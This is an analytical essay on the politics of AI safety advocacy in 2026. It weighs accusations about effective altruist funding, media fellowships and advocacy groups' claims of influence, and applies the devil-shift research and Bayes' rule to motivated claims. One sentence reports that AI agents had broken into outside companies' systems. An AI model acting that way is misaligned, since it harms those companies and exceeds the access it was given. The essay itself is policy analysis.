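On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted a series of messages calling the fear of AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy" against the country and his legacy. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology summit and assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over. The previous week, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

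Defense officials attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner.

The administration stood to gain from the claims because it was trying to prevent AI regulation. Forlini reports that it feared both losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. Midterm elections were seven weeks away, and legislators could more easily ignore worry about AI if voters came to see it as the belief of an odd elite.

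An outside political adviser to Trump wrote the memo that later coverage attributed to the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that it circulated inside the White House and that the adviser wrote it with Trump in mind as the reader. An adviser who writes for the president has reason to confirm what the president already thinks. Sources also told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety.

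The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the effective altruist network. Part of this is right. Scribner cites reporting by Time that found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. But the memo exaggerates in placing Dario Amodei among the movement's founders, who were philosophers at Oxford. Anthropic's denials are also narrower than they sound. When Daniela Amodei told Wired that she did not identify with the terminology, she was rejecting a label, which doesn't rule out the ties that Time reported.

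Recent events also made it harder to claim that an ideological network had manufactured the alarm. AI agents had broken into the systems of outside companies. Afterwards, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development, according to Curi and Caputo. These men run rival companies, so showing that effective altruist donors arranged their agreement would take a good deal of evidence.

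### One set of grants, two opposite motives

Accusers largely agree on who paid whom, but they contradict each other about what the donors want. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that the company would benefit from the rules. Eleven months later Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would want rules that could cripple their own firms. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on AI journalism grants, contains both charges in a single paragraph. The donors supposedly want AI "regulated to death" and also want a regulatory moat that would protect Anthropic, in which Moskovitz holds shares.

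Both can be true of different rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.2% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million loses half. If the start-up closes and its customers move to the large company, the large company may come out ahead. If the law instead exempts small developers, the start-up pays nothing and the large company bears the cost alone. A ban on training more powerful models would hurt the large company even more. A list of donors is compatible with all three cases, so one has to read what a rule requires and whom it covers to find out whom it favours.

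But a single rule cannot both protect Anthropic and ruin it. The two accounts also weaken each other as evidence of motive. If Trump is right that the rules would cripple the companies asking for them, then those companies are acting against their commercial interest, which is a reason to think they believe in the danger. If Sacks is right that the rules would help Anthropic, then its request is no longer the puzzle Trump describes, and it is much weaker evidence of sincerity.

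The grants, placements and shareholdings are equally well documented under both stories. But the contradiction between the stories shows that the accusers assumed the donors' motives rather than learning them from those facts, so a reader can accept the financial record and still give the account of motives little weight.

### Campaigners on present harms

Some of the most persistent critics of the AI safety community favour regulation. They work on discrimination, surveillance or labour conditions, and they compete with the safety community for legislators' time, press coverage and grants. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argues in a position paper that "superintelligence" gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as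 the sole focus.

The group would gain if policymakers agreed, since it works on present or near-future problems. Its claim is more modest than the White House's because it alleges no conspiracy and concedes part of its rivals' case. That makes it less useful as propaganda and somewhat more credible. As with Venkatasubramanian's similar complaint about Congress, it is unclear whether one subject takes attention from the other. Alarm about extinction could also persuade a legislator to spend three hours on AI instead of one, leaving some time for discrimination.

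### The devil shift

Self-interest is only part of the explanation, because people also sincerely misjudge their opponents. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin called this the "devil shift" in a 1987 study of a long dispute over land use around Lake Tahoe. They argued that political actors see their opponents as more powerful than they are and more "evil", meaning further from their own views and worse in their motives. People remember defeats more vividly than victories, so the other side always seems to be winning. They also find it hard to think well of both themselves and their opponents. In the study, participants wrongly doubted their opponents' motives and reasonableness, but the evidence that they overestimated their opponents' power was mixed.

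Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, tested both parts on nine major Swiss policy decisions made between 2001 and 2006, including a pension reform and a nuclear energy law. They interviewed representatives of 212 participants and sorted 142 of these into coalitions that shared views and worked together. Then they compared what opponents thought of each participant with a more neutral measure:

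- **Power.** They took the share of an organisation's opponents who named it as very influential, and subtracted the share of all interviewees who did. In the pension reform, every opponent on the left named the Radical Democratic Party, against 87% of all interviewees, which gives an overestimate of 0.13.
- **Malice.** They asked participants whose views differed from their own, then compared the answers with how differently the two sides rated four to seven parts of the final outcome. The left's perceived distance from the same party was 0.89 and the measured distance 0.45, an overestimate of 0.44.

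The pension example suggests that both effects exist, but the nine decisions together support only one. On average, opponents did not significantly overestimate each other's power in any decision, and they significantly underestimated it in three. But they exaggerated the distance between their views in seven, by 21 to 40 percentage points. The two exceptions were an immigration law and an agreement with the European Union on borders and asylum.

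*Politicians' distorted perceptions* (Jordi, 2016), a less careful popular account of the research written for the institute where two of the researchers worked, says that political actors tend to see opponents as more influential than they are, and that this happens even in Switzerland. This matches the theory, but the averages do not support the theory's claim about opponents' power.

The measure of power has a weakness that matters for a target as notorious as effective altruism, because an organisation's "real" power is an average of opinions that includes its opponents'. If everyone in Washington overrated a group equally, the gap between its opponents' view and its "real" power would be zero. Opponents also pull the average towards their own view. If they make up half the interviewees and all name the group, while 60% of the others do, the average is 80% and the measured gap is 20 points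 instead of 40.

Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents*, found a much stronger pattern for perceived power in Swedish disputes over wolves, bears and other large carnivores. They surveyed members of regional wildlife committees in 2013 and 2017 and asked which interests had most power over policy. In southern Sweden in 2017, 93% of the conservation coalition named hunters, but only 18% of the hunting coalition did. In the hunting coalition, 68% named conservationists, against 21% of the conservation coalition. The groups were small, with 14 and 38 people, but the same pattern appeared in all three regions and both years. The study had no separate measure of power, so it shows that the two sides disagreed, but not which was wrong or by how much.

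The effect seems to depend on the kind of conflict. Fischer and colleagues found that people misjudged interest groups, parties and powerful organisations more than state agencies and weak organisations, and that the effect was stronger in disputes about economic and social policy. At Lake Tahoe, later surveys found fewer people affected after a negotiated plan in 1987 replaced open conflict with cooperation. In Sweden, however, four more years on the same committees did not change the effect.

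Swiss lawmaking relies much more on consensus than American AI politics does, so the distortion may well be larger in the United States. The Swiss results suggest that accusers misjudge donors' motives more than their power. The capture claims fit that pattern, since the evidence for money and access is decent but the accounts of motive contradict each other.

### How safety groups describe industry money

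Safety groups face the same temptation. In Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, a spokesman for Public First Action said that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy" the 2026 elections. Alex Bores, the New York candidate who had sponsored AI legislation, said in his concession speech that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

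The industry's super PAC spent about $8 million attacking Bores, but Public First Action spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Groups that favoured AI safeguards had also outspent pro-industry groups nationally, by nearly $28 million to $22 million on the year's elections, although the safety side's speeches gave the opposite impression. Fortune (2026) reported the national totals three days after the vote, citing Transformer's count of official filings.

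The industry still had large reserves. Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million after passing $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Campaign spending is also a poor measure of influence, because companies lobby officials directly and some executives can call the president. Safety groups may be right that the industry is stronger overall, but election spending up to June does not show it.

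Advocates can also underrate an opponent, as the Swiss participants often did. On June 22, the day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had raised support for Bores. He lost. The ads may have had nothing to do with his loss, and Piper could be right that they drew attention to him, but she called the effort a failure before the result was known. Her article appeared in The Argument, a magazine that had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on progress and economic growth.

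### Journalists as parties to the dispute

Journalists gain readers and reputation from revealing a hidden network, and interest in the subject rises when a president attacks it. The day after Trump's posts, Mizell (2026) wrote about the subject for Fox News in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Two days later, Crozier (2026) did the same for the Washington Examiner in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The timing is not evidence of coordination, since editors assign stories on whatever is in the news.

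Critics make a more serious charge, that safety donors pay for some of the coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of early-career reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Coefficient Giving is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, is another. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

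The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets, so readers can't tell whether the fellowship affected the fellows' coverage. Many of its examples, such as chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating and the electricity used by data centres, concern present harms rather than the catastrophes the donors are known for fearing. The Examiner also concedes that fellows wrote some positive stories and that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give any newsroom a reason to run them.

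Tarbell says that donors have no say over coverage and that it chooses fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Coefficient Giving also denies any involvement in coverage decisions. Dossier's tone is overheated, but it reasonably answers that an organisation that chooses which reporters to pay can affect coverage without editing their copy. Tarbell has in fact described its ideal applicant as someone concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. As with the Horizon fellowships, this kind of selection makes some influence likely but doesn't show how much. That would require knowing what the newsrooms would have published with other reporters, or with none.

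Tarbell also runs Transformer, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, and Transformer has published criticism of its own side. It reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, while Leading the Future named all its donors. An outlet under its funders' orders would have little reason to print that. The article may still have helped Transformer by making it look independent, and one critical article is weak evidence about the rest of its coverage.

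The AI industry also funds the media. OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million in cash and software credits into a newsroom programme run by the Lenfest Institute, according to ProPublica, one of the publishers that joined. The money supports AI engineering, not reporting about AI, so it is a less direct route to favourable coverage than paying a reporter. It could still make a newsroom reluctant to offend a sponsor.

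Paid social media posts are closer to propaganda. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) describes at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, in which more than 80 influencers on X promoted articles that mostly attacked safety advocates or supported the industry. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, traced the posts' shortened links through a web address that the marketing firm Urban Legend appears to use to count clicks. The firm's terms, archived in 2023, provide for paying influencers by results.

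This evidence makes payment likely, but it is weaker on who the clients were. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI, a group that Leading the Future funds. Dowdell connects others to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to Sacks, partly because they promoted articles by one of its advisers, but somebody else could have paid for that promotion. Urban Legend declined to comment, and most of its campaigns have nothing to do with AI. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, criticizes AI companies, so it gains from the story just as the Examiner gains from stories about Tarbell.

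### What the accusers found

A self-interested claim can still be true, as the dispute over Tarbell shows. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that Tarbell was paying the story's author and took money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. The company plainly wanted to discredit an embarrassing report, but it was right about the money, and NBC added a disclosure, as Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The disclosure did not make the reporting about the legal threats wrong, and Tarbell's director noted that OpenAI had not addressed the findings.

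Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. A media ethics specialist he asked about the arrangement declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Coefficient Giving's communications director, who answered his questions, had been executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. None of this shows misconduct, but it supports the critics' complaint that the donors have so much money and so many contacts in journalism that disinterested judges are hard to find.

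Critics have also found ties that might surprise a campaign's supporters. Humans First presents itself as a conservative movement for AI safeguards, and more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to vet the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origin. That helps in judging how spontaneous the campaign was, but it doesn't show that Bannon and the other signatories were insincere. Critics who call the whole group "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement, would also need evidence about the signatories.

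Much of the best evidence in the dispute came from critics' investigations. Politico's reporting revealed the RAND researcher's private email about licensing and the change in how Horizon's founders described their recruits. The safety groups and sympathetic journalists have uncovered similar evidence about the industry's influencers. Investigators with a grudge will read tax filings that others would not, and their motives don't make the filings less authentic.

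Accusers' grudges affect which filings they read. Critics of effective altruism seldom look for industry money, and critics of the industry seldom look for money from AI safety funders. Neither group has much reason to publicize a grant that changed nothing. The public record therefore contains many payments that someone found suspicious and few that turned out not to matter, which makes outside money look more effective than it may be.

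## What safety groups gain from overstating or playing down their influence

The groups these critics accuse also have reasons both to overstate and to play down their influence. A group that wants a grant benefits from saying it changed a law, but it benefits from saying it only offered advice when a hostile reporter calls or when it wants a meeting with a senator who distrusts its donors.

### Grants for groups that can show a win

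The money available to groups that can convince a funder has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also now decides faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it.

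This money pays mainly for research and training, whose results a funder can inspect. A policy group that wants similar sums has to describe meetings the funder did not attend, and a funder who decides quickly has little time to check that account by calling the offices involved.

Commercial lobbyists face the same temptation. The legal scholars Matthew Stephenson and Howell Jackson argued in 2010 that lobbyists are imperfect agents of their clients. A client can't easily see what a lobbyist did, or know what Congress would have done anyway, so the lobbyist can exaggerate the value of the work. Donors who fund work against AI catastrophe may be even easier to mislead, because they may never learn whether a grant made a disaster less likely, while a company eventually learns whether a rule cost it money.

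### Reasons to claim less

American tax law gives many groups a reason to play down their influence. A charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts may lobby only within limits. Most charities can choose a formula that lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $5 million could therefore spend $400,000.

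Lobbying is defined narrowly. It covers attempts to influence specific legislation, but not technical advice that a committee requests in writing, or nonpartisan research. A charity that calls its work education is often right, and it also stays clear of the limit on lobbying. Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. These groups can be franker about what they want from Congress.

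Horizon has further reasons for caution. It needs both Republican and Democratic offices to accept its fellows, and an office that suspected a fellow of working for a donor could decline the next one. Boasting that its fellows had written a law its donors wanted would also invite a complaint under the House ethics guidance on fellowships. Its silence about such laws is therefore to be expected whether or not its fellows influenced any.

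Hostile attention also encourages groups to describe their influence cautiously. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the British institute that Senator Cruz accused of illegal foreign influence. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its American work as "informing US policymakers" and mentions a growing number of requests for expert input from governments and AI companies. The institute also plans a larger presence in Washington. It had good reason to choose mild wording after Cruz's letter, but that wording also suits a research body that spent part of the year comparing the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

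Some insiders acknowledge their movement's influence despite the pressure to play it down. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, said in November 2026 that effective altruism had grown large enough to be "really influencing the world", eNCA reported. The White House was attacking the movement for its influence at the time.

### Horizon's accounts to donors, applicants and reporters

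Founders Pledge tells donors that Horizon is "one of the best bets" for supporting technical talent in government. Its staff interviewed fellows and people who work in policy, who vouched for Horizon's ability to find good placements. By then Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows in federal departments, both chambers of Congress and influential think tanks. Founders Pledge concedes that it is too early to judge the effect on careers, and argues that expertise guards against too much regulation as well as too little. It tells donors a good deal about fellows' access to government but gives no example of a law that a fellow changed.

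Reporters hear instead that Horizon does not "take or advance particular policy positions", as it told the Washington Examiner.

Both statements can be true, because an organisation can put people in offices that write AI policy without telling them what to write. The statements differ in emphasis, since donors hear how close the fellows are to power, while reporters hear that Horizon doesn't tell the fellows how to use that power.

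The fellow profiles come closer to a conflict, since one credits a fellow at a House committee with "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour. In a job board text for people considering the 2026 fellowship, the Horizon Institute for Public Service also directs applicants to a page called "Fellow Accomplishments". By advertising what fellows did in office, Horizon takes some credit for work that, by its own account, the fellows' hosts directed.

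That still doesn't make export controls Horizon's own position. "Supporting" could mean arguing for new controls or helping the committee oversee existing ones. There would be a contradiction if Horizon had picked the fellow because she favoured controls, or had promised a donor that she would promote them, but the Examiner reported neither. It quoted a source close to Horizon as saying that fellows disagree about export controls. The source was not neutral, but the Examiner also reported that some fellows had published essays opposing the apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation, and anyone can read those essays.

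The most likely real contradiction is between the programme's 2022 recruitment text and its later denial that it screened anyone for their beliefs, but the two conflict only if both describe the first cohort.

Horizon's denial is also narrower than it sounds, because of the word "particular". Remco Zwetsloot, director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that society cannot rely only on companies to govern important technologies and that government has "a critical role to play". An opponent of AI regulation could reasonably call that a policy position, though it doesn't commit Horizon to any bill. *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, an advertisement for a job on Horizon's own staff, offers a chance to "shape the next generation of leaders in AI policy". This is a claim to influence over people, which Horizon has never denied having.

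The Chronicle interview took place about seven weeks after Politico's article. Asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot cited a fellow who had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. He expected many of the other benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people in government who can answer questions about technology. The example had nothing to do with AI, so it was safe to give at the time. It may also have been his clearest success, since it concerned a finished programme rather than a bill.

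Career figures also vary by audience. Founders Pledge and Horizon's job-board text both give 100% as the share of alumni who stayed in the field, but the job-board text counts graduate study as staying. By July 2026, Binghamton University's careers site gave applicants a figure of "over 90%", and the staff advertisement used "a large majority". These figures probably differ because the number of alumni grew and the definition changed, so they are not evidence of dishonesty. But a donor who reads only the Founders Pledge page sees the most flattering figure.

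### Coefficient Giving's list of wins

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger repeats a summary of the organisation's biggest successes that it drew up before changing its name. On housing, he credits grantees with leading the campaigns for two reforms, New York's City of Yes and California's SB 79. On AI, he says that the organisation "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and that its grantees went on to do "field-defining" work, including on governance, but he doesn't name any AI law.

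Lobbying limits can't fully explain the omission, since Berger was willing to name laws on housing. Grantees may have had less effect on AI laws, or claiming credit for those laws may have become risky, and the list fits both explanations equally well. The letter appeared in March 2026, five months after David Sacks accused Anthropic of causing the wave of state AI bills, and a funder that named one of the resulting laws as its own success would have given him a useful quotation.

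Four months later, Coefficient Giving was less reticent. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praised the Institute for Progress, a think tank the funder had supported early on, for an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". The institute works on science funding and high-skilled immigration as well as AI, and the announcement gives no example of a policy that would have been different without the institute. The praise also served Coefficient Giving's interests. Watney had co-founded the institute and was joining the funder to run its work on US AI policy, so a good record for the institute made both the early grant and his appointment look wise.

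The March letter and the July announcement don't contradict each other, because leaving an achievement off a list doesn't deny it. The funder was also open about wanting to affect policy, though some critics present this aim as a discovery. An older review on its website, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, listed "research and advocacy" among the work it paid for, along with efforts to find and support people who wanted advanced AI to turn out well.

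Berger's letter also shows that a funder can be careful about claiming credit. His organisation supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, but he says in a footnote that a colleague who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student deserves much more of the credit than the funding does.

### ControlAI's impact report

ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its appeal to donors, it makes bolder claims than Horizon has in anything it has published. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, wrote that in little more than a year the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and won the support of over 110 British lawmakers. He said its work "led to" two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The version on the group's website, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact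 report*, says the group "sparked" the debates.

Some of these claims assert more than others. ControlAI can count the people it briefed and the signatures on a campaign statement. By Miotti's count, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. Those lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they may have been more open to the message than their colleagues.

"Led to" is a claim about cause. Testing it would require knowing who asked for each debate, whether they had raised the subject before ControlAI contacted them, and who else had been pressing them. Miotti provides none of this information. He also writes that the group has "proven" that its method works, then describes 2026 as the year for turning momentum into policy change in Britain. By his own account, the method had produced supporters and debates but had not yet changed policy.

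ControlAI describes its work more softly to American readers than to donors. It calls its US work "strictly non-partisan" and focused on "informing lawmakers", whereas Miotti tells donors that the group "systematically and repeatedly" asks lawmakers to act. This is a difference of emphasis, because ControlAI also says on its US page that it briefs Congress on the need for a global ban. A group can demand a great deal from both parties and still be non-partisan, as long as it favours neither.

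Miotti reports more than 160,000 messages from constituents to American and British lawmakers. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which by themselves brought in an estimated five to ten supporters. That is roughly one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, so the number of messages is a poor measure of their effect, and briefings were far more effective.

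The same analysis compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concluded that more money for ControlAI's outreach would be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. However, much of its information came from ControlAI's report and staff, and it compared how quickly campaigns recruit lawmakers, which doesn't show whether they change the law.

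### Why people misjudge their own influence

Exaggeration need not be deliberate. The devil shift has a counterpart, the "angel shift", which is the tendency to think better of one's allies than they deserve. William Leach and Paul Sabatier used the term in a 2005 study of trust among people who manage American watersheds. Applied to influence, the angel shift would lead safety advocates to believe their side has achieved more than it has. But if allies err as the Swiss opponents did, they may exaggerate their side's virtue more than its influence.

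In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011) explain why groups' claims of credit mislead funders even when the groups believe them. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which used much the same methods. Both spent years building coalitions and worked out detailed plans. Congress passed the health law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck. If so, a funder who studied only the health campaign would have learned to copy methods that had just failed on climate.

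A group can look influential through luck alone. Suppose ten groups each campaign for a different bill, each bill has an independent 10% chance of passing, and none of the groups makes any difference. The chance that at least one bill passes is still 65%. Any group whose bill passes will report a victory, probably in good faith, and a funder who rewards victories will give it more money. The other groups then have a reason to choose bills that would pass anyway.

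Even a method that worked once may not work again, because opponents adapt. Teles and Schmitt give the example of phone calls to Congress, which once signalled mass support but became nearly useless after every campaign began to organise them. Groups also benefit from one another's work. A think tank may spend ten years making an idea respectable before an advocacy group joins in for the final vote and claims credit for the win.

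Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge their grants together over a long period, and to assess organisations instead of individual campaigns. They would rely on grantmakers' trained judgment and on a group's reputation among its peers. They acknowledge that rivals for the same money may judge each other too harshly, and friends too kindly. This problem applies strongly to AI safety, where a few organisations share donors and former colleagues. Teles and Schmitt still think that people in a policy network usually form reasonably accurate views of which peers do good work and whom policymakers take seriously. They base their case on examples and experience, not on measurements of how accurate such views are. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review treats their position as one side of a debate about whether evaluators can use more objective evidence.

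### Accounts of failure

The Center for AI Policy set out in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and closed in 2025 for lack of money. That spring its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations and warned that the group would have to shut down within 30 days. The group was a 501(c)(4), and he described its lobbying freely. He said it had held 406 congressional meetings and that offices had accepted its edits to bills in three cases. The edits included strengthening a safety office and protecting the financial independence of its officials.

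Green-Lowe would not name the offices, because that would breach Washington norms. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. All of this could be true, but a donor reading the appeal could not check it, and one reader replied that the accomplishments seemed hard to verify.

Other parts of the appeal are easier to test. Green-Lowe wrote that a letter from Representative Tom Kean to AI executives echoed wording from the group's survey of candidates. Anyone with both texts could compare them, though a match would be weak evidence of the group's influence if other safety groups used the same phrases. Green-Lowe also credited the group with turning media coverage of AI safety from suspicion about its donors to earnest support. The Examiner published its article on Horizon's donors that November, and the White House campaign came the following year,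 so any such change was partial or brief.

Later accounts of the closure blamed both the group's own hiring mistakes and funders who preferred research to advocacy and set the bar too high for advocacy groups. Green-Lowe argued that the main AI safety funders used no written criteria for most governance grants and might favour researchers they knew. The admission about hiring is more credible because it embarrasses the people who made it. Blaming funders protects the staff's reputation and supports the case for giving other advocates more money, which was the stated purpose of Green-Lowe's series of posts.

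He may still be right about the funders. He objected to informal judgment by people who know the field, which is close to what Teles and Schmitt recommend. Their method may well be the best available, but a rejected group can't tell whether the grantmaker found its work poor or preferred a friend's. Funders would also rather say that a group was ineffective than that they misjudged it. Some people suspected that hostile press articles had scared the funders off. If so, the refusal is weak evidence of what the group achieved in Congress.

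Safety groups' failures are probably underreported. A group that closes has little money or staff to write about what went wrong, and one that survives has reason not to publicize failed work. People who do write about these failures tend to be making an argument.

### Insiders as witnesses

Despite these problems, insiders are often the only people who can say what happened. If an adviser suggests a clause in a meeting, only the adviser and the staff in the room may know where it came from. Critics who dismiss every insider account as self-serving have to rely on people who weren't there.

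Some insider claims are easy to confirm. The advocacy group Encode announced that it was co-sponsoring California's SB 53, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists it as one of three sponsors. The Institute for Law & AI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that a member of the institute advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the office could confirm or deny this. Both groups claim a role without saying how much difference it made. Encode's claim that it "helped pass" an Illinois statute is harder to check because almost any supporter could say the same.

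Statements to colleagues can be franker than published ones, but speakers may still tailor them to their listeners. When Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed export controls and a coming executive action, he was also encouraging his employees.

Confidential claims can sometimes be checked. A funder considering Green-Lowe's appeal could have asked him privately for the names of the three offices and then called them. Members of Congress rarely want to credit an outsider with a bill, so confirmation from their staff would have been stronger evidence than a denial.

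## How much a motivated claim should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets readers calculate how much more weight a reluctant confirmation deserves than a routine denial. It also explains why most statements in the dispute over AI policy, from both accusers and insiders, should barely change anyone's estimate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

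The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To take account of new evidence, a reader multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely either way. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

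In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to applying Bayes' rule to single historical cases, Fairfield and Charman (2017) recommend recording a statement used as evidence as "source S stated X". The reader knows that the source said X, but not whether X is true. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how likely the source was to say X under each hypothesis.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a donor-funded fellow wrote the main clause of an AI law. A super PAC that opposes the law then announces that a fellow did. The probability that the super PAC would say this is perhaps 0.9 if the claim is true and perhaps 0.75 if it is false, because the accusation is useful to it either way. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and the probability that a fellow wrote the clause rises from 20% to about 23%.

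Suppose the sponsor's chief of staff tells a reporter the same thing, although she would much rather her boss got the credit. People in her position seldom admit this, so the probability that she would say it might be only 0.3 even if it were true. If it were false, she would have almost no reason to say it, and the probability might be 0.03. The ratio is 10, which raises the estimate to about 71%.

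These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often super PACs or chiefs of staff say such things falsely. The starting estimate is also a judgment, and it makes a large difference:

| Estimate beforehand | After the super PAC's statement | After the admission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |

The chief of staff made a claim against interest, meaning one that could hurt the person making it, so she is less likely to have made it if it is false. The super PAC would have made its claim whether or not it was true, so the claim is almost no evidence. The super PAC may still be right, and a reader who lowers the estimate because an interested party made the accusation is also making a mistake.

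A ratio also compares two particular explanations. Fairfield and Charman advise against comparing a claim with its bare negation, because a claim can be false in many ways. In their example, a murder suspect's glove at the scene of the crime is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, the chief of staff's admission helps to decide whether the fellow or the senator's permanent staff wrote the clause, but not whether another group would have supplied the same clause a week later.

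### Denials, evasions and silence

Denials need the same treatment. Suppose the probability that a group would deny involvement in a law is 0.98 if it had no part in it and 0.9 if it did. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, so a denial lowers a 20% estimate that the group was involved to about 19%. Horizon's statements that it pursues no particular policy goals carry roughly this weight, because it would have good reason to make them whether or not they were true.

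A group's denial that it influenced a law can raise the estimate of its influence only if groups that did influence the law deny it more often than groups that didn't. Some critics treat a denial as a sign of guilt because a guilty group would deny everything, but an innocent group would also deny the claim. If denials did raise the estimate, admissions would have to lower it, so critics cannot consistently count both as evidence of influence.

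With the same figures, a group's failure to deny involvement when asked is some evidence that it was involved. The probability of no denial is 0.1 if the group was involved and 0.02 if it wasn't, a ratio of 5, so the estimate rises from 20% to 56%. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports a real case, in which Senator Blumenthal's office refused to say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The office could have given a short denial, and Senator Young's office gave something close to one. If an office would be evasive 60% of the time when the fellow was working on the plan and 20% of the time when he or she wasn't, a reader who began with even odds should move to 75%. This estimate covers only whether the fellow worked on the plan. Some offices never discuss their staff, and for them the ratio would be close to 1.

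Plain silence is weaker evidence, because press offices ignore many questions. If Senator Banks's office leaves such questions unanswered 75% of the time when a fellow shaped the bill and 70% of the time when none did, its silence raises a 20% estimate that one did to 21%. Critics have been silent too. In 2026, Senator Cruz's office did not respond when a reporter asked about his July 2024 complaint that the National Science Foundation had not answered his staff's questions about outside AI experts.

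### Admissions that are really boasts

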